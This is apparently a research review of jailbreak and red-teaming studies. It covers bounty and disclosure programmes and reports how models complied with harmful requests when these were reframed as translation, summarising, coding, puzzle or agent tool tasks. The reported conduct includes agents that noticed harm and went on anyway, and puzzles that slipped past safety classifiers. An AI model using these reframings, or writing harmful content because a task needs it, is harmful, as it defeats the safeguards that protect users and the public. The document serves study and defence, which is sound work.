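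Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, require attacks to work repeatedly. To win the full reward in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat. For attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. To support a claim about a task shape, red-teamers need to show both that it works across subjects, which the five-question rule tests, and that it works reliably, which the 50% rule tests.

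### Where the ideas come from

The fullest account of how red-teamers think comes from interviews that Inie and colleagues conducted with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The interviewees included professional red-teamers, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Many of the methods they demonstrated had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study was published, but their working habits are still informative.

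Few of the red-teamers interviewed followed a plan. They became curious about whether a model would do something, tried variations for anywhere from 15 minutes to an afternoon, and borrowed freely from what others had posted online. Several relied on intuition about what a model could and couldn't do. One said that much of the work was finding ways to "reframe the thing that you want to get it to do" in an innocuous setting. Another thought that changing the context led the model to associate the situation with a different set of priorities. This explanation is close to mismatched generalisation, a term Wei and colleagues published months after the interview.

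One interviewee worked more systematically, using a grid with about 10 to 20 kinds of attack on one side and groups of people the model might treat unfairly on the other, to see where the model failed most. A grid of task types and subjects would suit task reframing, because empty cells would show which combinations nobody has tried. Most interviewees kept no structured records, though many felt they should. Because they didn't record their failures, nobody can work out how often reframing succeeded for them.

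Another participant wrote the model's standing instructions, including a rule never to reveal a certain answer, and then tried to get the model to reveal it. The participant already knew the answer, so any leak was easy to spot and did no harm. The bread assistant is a test of this kind. Such tests are limited because a rule in the instructions differs from a refusal the model learned from thousands of examples, and a reframed task that gets past one may not get past the other.

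In interviews that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues published in 2026, 20 of 22 practitioners described red teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts, and they wanted to cover as much of it as they could. Several added that coverage means little without diversity, because many prompts in a large collection differ by only a few words. People who reused public datasets found that the prompts in them also repeated one another in structure, syntax and subject. This is a serious gap for task reframing. A thousand rewordings of "How do I bake sourdough?" all pose the same kind of task, and a model could refuse every one of them without anybody learning how it handles a translation task. Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may well do better.

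Microsoft's red team starts by working out what a system can do and where people will use it, which is the first of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Applications and features made up 45% of the products the team tested, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Testers can find kinds of task to try this way without a theory of how safety training generalises. If a company sells a tool that summarises documents, for example, someone has to test it on documents it should handle carefully. The team found that automation helps to cover more risks but human judgement remains crucial. Experienced judgement may be scarce, however. More than half of the 17 participants in *Organization Matters*, a study of people in or close to red teaming in China, had been doing the work for less than a year.

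Red-teamers' choices of what to try also depend on what their employers tell them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways the instructions varied, such as their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. The kind of task to try is not one of the 13, although some instructions suggest strategies in their examples.

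The researchers then ran a simulation using five sets of instructions that real organisations had written for human red-teamers. They adapted each set to three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model followed each version against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those at the middle level of detail. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers varied only the harm and its level of detail, and left the other properties of the five original sets as they were.

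A language model may not follow instructions the way a person does, and the simulation did not compare forms of task. Still, Feffer and colleagues conclude that the risks an exercise covers are largely chosen in advance, and this applies here. If the instructions describe red teaming as asking forbidden questions, red-teamers will probably ask questions, and finding no failures will be little evidence of how the model handles other tasks.

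### Reporting a find

Once a result passes the checks, the red-teamer needs to tell the developer before people who would misuse it find out. Wei and colleagues shared their preliminary findings with OpenAI and Anthropic and coordinated with them before publishing. They also described their strongest attacks only in general terms and left out the prompts. Withholding them protects less when the attack is a simple change of task, because readers may be able to work out most of it from a general description.

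Many developers have no process for receiving reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful subjects, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, but the exclusions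 are in the companies' own published rules.

Google lets users flag a bad response from within its product, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found nowhere to describe the method that produced the response. Developers need to know the method to fix a task-reframing jailbreak, because a developer who sees only a leaked sourdough recipe may block that recipe without fixing how the model handles translation. Google argues that bounties and disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because such problems take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The past-tense retraining experiment partly supports both views, since retraining closed the gap but increased over-refusal.

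Where companies do accept reports of jailbreaks, they accept only some kinds. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks in general and responses that anyone could find through a search engine. It runs private programmes for certain harms instead. OpenAI later made its biology bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but only for jailbreaks that defeat its whole biosafety challenge. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements that cover their prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements can stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's biology programme has similar terms. Its channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it, and researchers may publish at an agreed time and report their findings to other companies. None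 of these programmes would cover a finding that translation defeats refusals about fraud.

Developers and researchers also disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. Anthropic has said that no agreed framework exists, and proposed one for cybersecurity in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that it scores a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. The gain is measured against what attackers can already do. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of the software flaw Log4Shell: a model that identified it before it became public would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that identifies it now gives them nothing new. By this standard, a jailbreak that produced an ordinary sourdough recipe would score zero, however ingenious the reframing, because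 such recipes are already widely available. The score is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor guide to whether the refusal generalises, since the same gap might later expose something worse.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from most other flaws in a model's behaviour. Transluce gives developers advance notice of vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks that work across many subjects and weaknesses tied to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A reframed task that gets past refusals on only one mild subject would probably count as a behavioural flaw, and one that works on every subject as a vulnerability, so the red-teamer has to test several subjects before knowing how to report it.

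Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that one flaw can affect several companies' models, but researchers often tell only one developer or nobody. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that puts part of this proposal into practice. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, but developers are free to ignore the reports CERT/CC sends them.

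## Do models guard content they are asked to translate, summarise or classify?

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful passages and asked for ordinary work on them, such as a translation or a summary. The harmful content therefore came from the user, not from the model's own knowledge. The researchers call a model's tendency to carry on with the work "in-content harm risk".

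### How the experiment worked

The researchers generated a large supply of harmful text with an uncensored model, one trained to comply with any request. They began with ten categories from OpenAI's moderation policy and kept 50 of the model's questions in each. The model then wrote five answers to every question, 2,500 in total. OpenAI's Moderation API, a safeguard classifier, flagged 1,357 of the answers as harmful, and the researchers used these as test passages. Two people read a random sample of 400 and, after discussing the cases they had labelled differently, agreed that all were harmful. In a separate check, real posts from the forum 4chan produced about the same results as machine-written versions of them.

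The ten categories cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with some subdivided by threats, intent or graphic detail. None covers weapons or cyberattacks, and only one consists of instructions. The passages are therefore mostly offensive or disturbing, and the experiment provides little evidence about how models handle technical knowledge that could help somebody do harm.

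Chu and colleagues chose nine tasks and grouped them by how much the response depends on the user's text:

- Mostly on the user's text: translating, polishing and summarising it.
- Partly on the user's text: extending it, writing a story based on it and explaining it.
- Mostly on the model's own knowledge: writing new posts in the style of the passage, writing new posts on its topic and suggesting how to spread its ideas.

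Every model performed all nine tasks on every passage, which gave 12,213 responses per model. The Moderation API labelled each response as harmful or harmless. The researchers then calculated the number of harmful responses per passage (0 to 9) and the harmful response rate for each task, which is the share of passages that led to a harmful response. The table gives each model's average on both measures.

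| Model | Harmful responses per passage (out of 9) | Average rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.178 | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 | 0.680 | 8.7% |
| Gemma | 1.061 | 11.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 | 38.9% |
| Vicuna | 3.868 | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 | 3.942 | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 | 44.8% |

The number of harmful responses per passage should be nine times the rate, and for most of the models it roughly is. For Llama 3, however, a rate of 4.3% implies about 0.39 harmful responses per passage, more than twice the published number. Llama 3 is the most resistant model on either figure.

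Newer models did not do consistently better. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the latest releases, produced far more harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo or the two Llama models.

### Which tasks and which passages

Results varied greatly by type of task. The next table averages them across the nine models and adds a groundedness score from 1 to 5, which estimates how much the harmful responses drew on the user's passage.

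| Task | Harmful response rate | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summarising | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Explaining | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Writing a story | 32.5% | 4.75 |
| Polishing | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Extending | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Suggesting how to spread the ideas | 14.5% | 4.65 |
| Writing posts in the same style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| Writing posts on the same topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

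Translation led to the most harmful responses on average. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for it was 61%, and Qwen3's was 96%.

The subject of the passage also mattered. Across all nine models, a passage of graphic violence led to an average of 4.8 harmful responses out of nine, and a hateful passage led to 0.9. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average was 7.2 for graphic violence but only 0.6 for self-harm instructions. Models evidently guard some user-supplied content, even in tasks they would normally perform.

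These rates depend on the Moderation API's labels, which matched human labels on about 81% of a sample of 600 responses. The API was also used to select the passages, so it should flag a faithful translation of almost any of them. The translation rate therefore mostly measures how often a model complies. It may be too low, because the API may miss harmful content in Chinese, the language the models were translating into. Human judges labelled all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's translations of the 94 hateful passages harmful, whereas the model's rate across all categories was 80% by the API's labels.

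Chu and colleagues also told the models to check the passage for harm before starting work. They report results for six of the older models on translating the 94 hateful passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models had rates below 5%. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their own verdicts on the passage more than 93% of the time. The researchers conclude that models can recognise harmful material but don't always check for it. They did not show that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro would respond the same way. Every passage was harmful, so the experiment could not test whether the instruction makes models refuse harmless ones.

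### An earlier result

In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) had already found uneven protection in models that developers have since replaced. They divided 205 harmful prompts among four kinds of task and counted how many each model answered. The table omits the fourth, writing code.

| Model | Writing text | Translating | Classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 91.8% | 51.8% |
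| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 29.4% | 80.4% |

The contrast with direct requests is large, but each task had its own prompts. The researchers based the writing requests on content that Meta's usage policy restricts, while the translation and classification prompts appear to have come mostly from collections of prejudiced statements. Some of the difference may therefore be due to subject or severity. The judge, GPT-4o, recorded only whether the model had answered or refused, so correctly labelling a hateful sentence as hateful would have counted as a successful attack.

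Jan and colleagues then trained the models further on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task, as a company might when adapting a model for a product. After training on harmless translations, Llama 3.1 answered 98% of the harmful translation prompts, up from 29%. The researchers then tried adding safety examples equal to 20% of the harmless data. When these examples were all text requests, the translation rate stayed at 98%, but the classification rate fell from 91% to 53%. When they came from MultiTaskBench, a safety dataset the researchers built to cover all four tasks, the rates fell to 35% for translation and zero for classification.

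In this model, refusals of text requests carried over partly to classification but not to translation. In GPT-4o-mini, the same text-only examples reduced both rates. MultiTaskBench included every task in the test, so its success doesn't show that varied examples protect a task they leave out. The researchers found that, for most versions, the training had little effect on refusals of harmless prompts. But they didn't check whether a content moderator could still get a hateful post classified, and examples that teach a model to refuse harmful classification prompts could well prevent that.

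### Is it a failure to do the work?

Chu and colleagues compare the models with human professionals, citing the code of ethics of IAPTI, an international association of translators. The code requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest, even though translating is harmless in itself. By that standard, a model fails whenever it translates one of the worse passages.

OpenAI has set a different standard in its *Model Spec*, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Under the first version (2024), a model "should never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" supplied by the user. This rule took precedence over the document's other content rules, as long as the model added no significant new information. The user had to supply the material directly, and a web address or book title was not enough.

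The following February, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) narrowed this to "limited requests". A model could still transform restricted content (including information hazards and sensitive personal data) and sensitive content such as erotica or gore. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it could not transform prohibited content, which covers only sexual content involving minors. Chu and colleagues left such material out of their passages, so their experiment did not test this limit.

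In October 2025, OpenAI published a version that kept almost the same wording (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rule.

Under the October text, a model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format what the user provides, and may improve the grammar, but it may use only material from that input. It may not invent or infer missing parts of disallowed content, or clarify or correct instructions meant to cause harm. Red-teamers use four kinds of task, and the rule permits two of them, transforming and classifying, but not debugging harmful instructions or completing an unfinished document. If bread recipes were restricted content, the assistant could translate a Welsh recipe into English but could not correct the amount of yeast or fill in a missing oven temperature. OpenAI allows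 no exception for good causes, including research.

Some of the results that Chu and colleagues count as failures are what OpenAI asks for. Translation and summarisation had the highest failure rates, and graphic violence drew the most harmful responses. OpenAI's Model Spec permits a model to translate or summarise gore that a user has supplied. The researchers took their definition of harmful content from OpenAI's usage policy, but they apply a much stricter standard than OpenAI does for handling it.

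Other results would be failures even by OpenAI's standard. The exception applies only to the rules on restricted and sensitive content, and OpenAI has a separate rule against encouraging self-harm, but GPT-5.2 gave an average of 2.9 harmful responses out of nine to passages of self-harm instructions. The Spec also doesn't allow a model to add to disallowed content, but GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 35% of all passages when asked to extend them. Some of those responses may have been harmful only because they repeated the passage.

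### A gap in training, or a lesson from it?

Chu and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves out this kind of work. They read 500 samples from a large public dataset that Anthropic released for training models on human preferences, and found none that resembled translation. This is direct evidence of a gap in one dataset and is consistent with mismatched generalisation, but it does not show what data Google or OpenAI used to train the models in the experiment.

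OpenAI's models may instead comply because the company taught them to. OpenAI wrote the first Model Spec partly as guidance for people who create training data, and said that parts of it came from guidance already in use. GPT-4o-mini, released two months later, answered 92% of the translation prompts in Jan and colleagues' tests, far more than the Google and Meta models. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than GPT-4 Turbo, which also fits this explanation because the GPT-4 Turbo version in the main results dates from April 2024, a month before the Spec appeared.

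The timing is only suggestive, because OpenAI had not yet trained models on the Spec itself when it published the first version, and other companies' models, Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro, also produced many harmful responses. Still, a red-teamer who sees an OpenAI model translate a hateful passage can't assume that this reveals a gap in safety training.

### Does it matter that the user already has the text?

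OpenAI mainly argues that transforming a text the user already has adds little danger. Someone who can paste in a bread recipe can already read it, and many simpler tools can translate it, reformat it or check its spelling. Refusing also gets in the way of legitimate uses. Moderators need to sort hateful posts, and researchers need to label them. A person who receives a threatening letter in an unfamiliar language needs a translation to find out that it is a threat. OpenAI's own examples are milder, such as a user who wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it.

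The argument is weaker when the user has the text but can't use it. A baker who reads only English can do little with a Welsh recipe, so a translation gives them something new, even though every detail was in the original. A free translation tool might do the same job, but that raises the question of whether the tool should refuse too.

It also matters less that the user already has a text when the harm comes from sending it to somebody else. A polished threat may do more damage than the user's own draft. Chu and colleagues give the example of a text on ways to bully people, which could do harm in French-speaking communities once a model has translated it from English. They also point out that translation can be part of a crime, citing a man convicted in a US court of giving material support to Al Qaeda, partly by translating extremist books and videos.

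OpenAI partly accepts that a model can't judge this for itself. It tells the model to assume that users have the right to provide their material, because the model often lacks the context to decide. OpenAI may instead block particular requests or monitor accounts for unusual activity. This approach is reasonable if those safeguards work, but testing the model alone can't show whether they do.

A final objection is that the model may add knowledge the user lacked. OpenAI's rule forbids this, so both sides can agree it is a failure. Testing for it requires a different kind of judge from those used in these experiments.

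### Separating content returned from content added

Let U be the set of harmful details in the user's input and R the set of harmful details in the response. The response then has two parts:

content returned = R ∩ U (details that were also in the input)

content added = R \ U (details that appear only in the response)

A judge that reads only the response can't determine whether the model copied every detail from the source text or supplied some itself. The Moderation API may flag a translation as harmful in either case. A judge that records only whether the model answered or refused has the same problem.

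To measure the difference, a red-teamer can list the details in the input before the test and then check the response for any others. Suppose the user's Welsh recipe gives the flour, water and yeast but no oven temperature. A faithful English translation also leaves the temperature out. If the translation includes one, the assistant has added it, and the red-teamer can record a failure without deciding whether translating recipes is acceptable. A recipe with a known mistake similarly shows whether the assistant quietly corrects the text. The direct question and the soup comparison described earlier serve as controls here too.

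The comparison has to be based on meaning, since a translation shares few words with the original. It also has to cover the whole response, including notes and explanations.

Chu and colleagues came close to this with their groundedness score, for which a small language model, Mistral 7B, rated how well each harmful response matched the user's passage. Harmful translations and summaries scored above 4.9 on average, which suggests the models were almost entirely returning what they had received.

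When asked to write posts in the style of a passage, Gemini 3 Pro wrote harmful posts for 41% of the passages. Their average groundedness was only 1.8, so most of the content was Gemini's own. Chu and colleagues say the harmful response rate on this task was below 1% for every model except Vicuna, but their detailed results also show 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's 41% rate is better evidence of a safety failure than its 61% rate for translation, but weaker evidence about harmless tasks, because asking for new posts in the style of a hateful passage is more or less asking for hateful posts.

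In a further experiment, the researchers compared the two sources of content directly. They asked for posts based on the 94 hateful passages, telling the models either to use only the passage or to use their own knowledge as well. Human judges rated GPT-4 Turbo's responses harmful 32 percentage points more often when it could use only the passage, and Vicuna's 23 points more often. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful either way. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than material from the user. However, models that could also use their own knowledge may simply have had more harmless things to write about.

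Groundedness is still a rough substitute for a list of added details. Responses to the extending task averaged 4.8, even though the task requires new material, so a high score evidently doesn't mean the model added nothing. The score also rates the response as a whole, so a translated recipe in which the assistant had supplied only the oven temperature would probably score close to 5, even though the temperature might be the one thing the user needed.

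## Do models guard content that a technical task calls for?

In the translation and summarising experiments, the harmful text came from the user. A technical task can instead require the model to supply harmful text from its own knowledge. Nobody can then argue that the user already had the text, and OpenAI's exception for user-supplied content would not cover it.

### Why code, data files and forms are a hard case

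Suppose a user asks the bread assistant to finish a recipe app. The user never asks how to bake, but the app needs a sourdough recipe. If the assistant writes one, it puts the recipe in a data file and may tell the user in the chat only that the app now works. An empty form field has the same effect as the gaps in the half-finished table described earlier.

Refusing also has a greater downside in this setting, because an app without its recipe is unfinished, whereas a polite refusal is a complete reply to a question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, point out that developers now train models by rewarding results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. This training gives a model a reason to finish a task that it should refuse.

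Examples of refusal in safety training seldom look like programming work. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *CodeAttack* that safety training consists mainly of natural-language requests and replies, whereas training on code rewards a model for completing programs accurately. Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives could therefore both contribute to jailbreaks framed as coding tasks.

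### Safety training and code in 2024

Ren and colleagues turned 520 harmful requests from a public test set into code-completion tasks and gave them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They made three versions of each task, which they ranked by how closely the input resembled ordinary language. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses, and on a sample of 50 requests its verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges at least 95% of the time.

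| Model | Closest to ordinary language | In between | Furthest from ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

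The averages rise as the input looks less like ordinary language, as mismatched generalisation predicts. However, the rate rose at both steps for only three of the eight models (Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4). The Llama 2 models were most vulnerable to the middle version, and the researchers found that smaller models often misread the task in the third. The ranking also relied on intuition, since nobody measured how far each version was from the safety-training data. The paper's headline claim, that the method got past every model more than 80% of the time, is roughly true only of the version that worked best on each model.

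Claude 2's rate also varied with the programming language. On a subset of 50 requests, it was 24% in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of languages such as Go in training data, but C++ is common and its rate was almost as high, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

They also looked for signs of competing objectives. When they added harmless, unrelated code to the prompts, the rate rose from 32% to 42% for the later GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% for Claude 2. Neither model fulfilled any plain requests, with or without the code. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts looked more like the programs the models had learned to complete. The differences are only five and nine requests out of 50, so this is weak support for the idea.

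### Tasks embedded in prompts

*The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) studied prompts in which the model must solve a small problem, such as a riddle or a cipher, to understand the rest. These "Task-in-Prompt" attacks are closer to disguise than to the recipe app, because the user still asks for the harmful content and uses the puzzle to hide part of the request.

Their benchmark combines ten kinds of puzzle, four harmful requests and three levels of difficulty, which gives 120 prompts. They ran it on six models, including GPT-4o. As a check, they first put the four requests to each model directly, 100 times each, and every model refused every time.

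All six models then failed on some of the prompts. For four of them, the best prompt for each request succeeded at least 96% of the time. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.2 resisted better, with best rates between 55% and 97%. The researchers tried each prompt in two wordings, which made 60 variants of every request, and these figures are for the most successful variant. GPT-4o's average across all 60 variants of the counterfeit money request was only 18%.

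Berezin and colleagues also applied their three best kinds of puzzle to the requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-4o complied with 3% of the plain requests and 86% of those rewritten as the most effective kind of puzzle, slightly more than the 82% they measured for the past-tense attack. The safeguard classifier Llama Guard 3 detected 98% of the plain requests but only 7% of those rewritten as the most effective kind. A keyword filter caught none of the puzzles because its list consisted of the words that the puzzles replaced.

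A language model judged the benchmark responses, and a manual check of 100 samples found its judgments 92% accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the puzzle from other cues in the prompt. A model may have inferred what the user wanted from the surrounding text.

### Internal safety collapse

Wu and colleagues studied programming tasks that require harmful content, rather than disguised requests. They call it "internal safety collapse" when a model refuses to produce some content if a user asks for it directly, but produces it during a programming task after inferring that the task needs it.

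They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 on three such jobs, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and compared the results with 14 existing jailbreak methods. GPT-4o scored the content for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a failure. The average failure rate was 92% for the programming jobs and 51% for the strongest prompt-based method.

By then, some of the older attacks had become much weaker. The method from *CodeAttack* succeeded on 1% to 11% of requests, depending on the model, while the past-tense attack still succeeded on 10% to 47%. Resistance to one way of presenting a request as code evidently did not protect the models in programming work generally. However, the *CodeAttack* method may be more effective than these figures indicate. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) measured an average success rate of 48% for it on Grok 4.1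 Fast, compared with the 11% that Wu and colleagues reported for Grok 4.1.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the technical task made the difference by asking the model directly for the same data in 100 successful cases. The model refused 74 times. In the other 26 cases, the task may have been unnecessary.

The models also failed more often when the job had a real use for the harmful content. GPT-5.2 failed 97% of the time on a genuine job, 43% on a made-up one and 23% on a job that had no reason to involve anything harmful. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the rates were 98%, 94% and 73%, although its made-up job was different. If an unfamiliar format were enough to defeat GPT-5.2's safety training, its three rates should have been much closer together. The job's need for harmful content seems to have made the model more likely to write it.

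OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward system that gives no reward for a seriously unsafe answer, even one that completes the task, yet GPT-5.2 failed in 88% of the main tests. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 similarly, it may have failed because the system applied to prompts the company had identified as safety-related, and a programming task may not look like one.

The 92% figure does not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues constructed the 53 jobs to bring out the failure and kept a job only if at least one of five trial models had failed on it. They state that the jobs "do not estimate its prevalence in ordinary tasks". They measured failure rates on only three jobs, all related to machine learning, because scoring the others would require experts in those fields. They have also recorded failures in newer models, including Claude Fable 5, but these are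 individual cases and can't be used to calculate a rate.

Some of this content also has legitimate uses. A company that builds a hate-speech filter needs hateful examples to train and test it. When Wu and colleagues trained an existing filter on text that the models had generated, its F1 score, which reflects both missed posts and false alarms, rose by 30 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. They concede that whether an output is a safety failure or an acceptable use depends on context. The model often has little of that context, because the files for a real filter and a pretended one may look the same.

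### How agents differ from chatbots

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps and can use tools, for example to read files, run programs or send messages. If a user pasted the whole recipe app into a chat, the need for a bread recipe would be clear from the start, and the bread assistant might refuse. As an agent, it might receive only an instruction to finish the app. The need for a recipe would then emerge partway through the work, from files the agent had opened itself, and no single message would look like a request for bread. A safeguard classifier that checked only the instruction and the final reply could miss the recipe.

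Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent gives more weight to a need it works out for itself, and some of the reasoning they recorded shows a model recognising the harm and carrying on. But agents did not fail more often overall. The four models averaged 92% when they received the whole job in one prompt and ran nothing, and 83% when they worked as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 88% to 92%, while Grok 4.1's fell from 97% to 74%. A lower rate does not necessarily mean more refusals, because Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate also fell, tended to explain how to finish a job without doing it.

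Other researchers have compared chatbots and agents by what they do. An agent uses a tool by filling in a kind of form, with the tool's name and a value for each field. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: one for a chatbot and two for a model with tools. Fixed rules checked the completed forms for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data. The main measure was

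divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe action with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

This leaves out requests the model would have accepted anyway. Across five open-weight models given ordinary prompts, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe. The prompts for models with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

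Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same user requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find out why, they measured how well the model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the agent. Most of the drop came from the tool descriptions, which software supplies in a rigid, nested format. Rewriting them as plain text with the same meaning raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776.

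Two other small models showed a similar pattern, and padding the chatbot's prompt to the same length with ordinary text had little effect. The format therefore seems to weaken refusal whatever the tools are for. Pan, Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate the format with taking action. Nobody has shown that the largest models respond the same way.

Coding agents have a similar weakness. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) reports that agents refused 44% of direct requests for unsafe operations, but that 74% of the same operations succeeded when they came up in realistic coding work. The paper calls this a 29-point gap, but that compares a refusal rate with a success rate. A fairer comparison is between the 74% and the 56% of direct requests that the agents did not refuse. Even if all of those succeeded,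 the coding context raised the success rate by at least 18 points. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) likewise found that refusals in direct chat did not predict what coding agents would write into files over a longer job.

A longer task can also give an agent more chances to refuse. According to *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), agents that operate a phone sometimes accept a harmful task at the first step and refuse partway through, so they refuse markedly more often over a whole task than at the start. Testing only the first step would make these agents look less safe than they are. But by the time an agent refuses, it may already have sent a message or saved a file.

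### Giving the model permission to fail

Pan, Wu and Yao proposed a defence aimed specifically at internal safety collapse. They describe a model's choice informally as picking the response with the highest value of

α × helpfulness + (1 − α) × safety

where α is the weight the model gives to helpfulness. If α is large and only harmful content will complete the job, the model supplies it. They argue that a general reminder to be safe does little to change this, because the model still has no other way to complete anything. Their method, SafeRedirect, adds a standing instruction that provides one. When technical work calls for harmful content, the model should deliberately let the job fail, give a fixed refusal and leave the content out. Refusing then becomes a task that the model can complete.

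They tested seven models on three of the programming jobs, with 100 harmful requests for each job. With the instruction, the average rate of unsafe output fell from 71.2% to 8.0%. With a general safety reminder instead, it was 55.0%. GPT-5.2 produced no unsafe output when given the instruction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced it 17% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 27%.

The researchers then removed parts of the instruction to see which mattered. Without permission to fail, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 4% to 49%, and it also rose for the two other models in this test. This supports the view that pressure to finish the job is part of the cause. When they replaced the list of specific kinds of technical work with a general mention of harmful content, Grok's rate rose to 90%, about the same as with no defence. The instruction may therefore offer little protection on some models when its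 author did not anticipate the kind of job.

The reduction within this experiment is more reliable than the rates themselves. Without any defence, GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the time in these tests and 88% in those of Wu and colleagues. On one of the three jobs, the two teams' figures were 20% and 82%. The teams used different judges, which may explain some of the difference.

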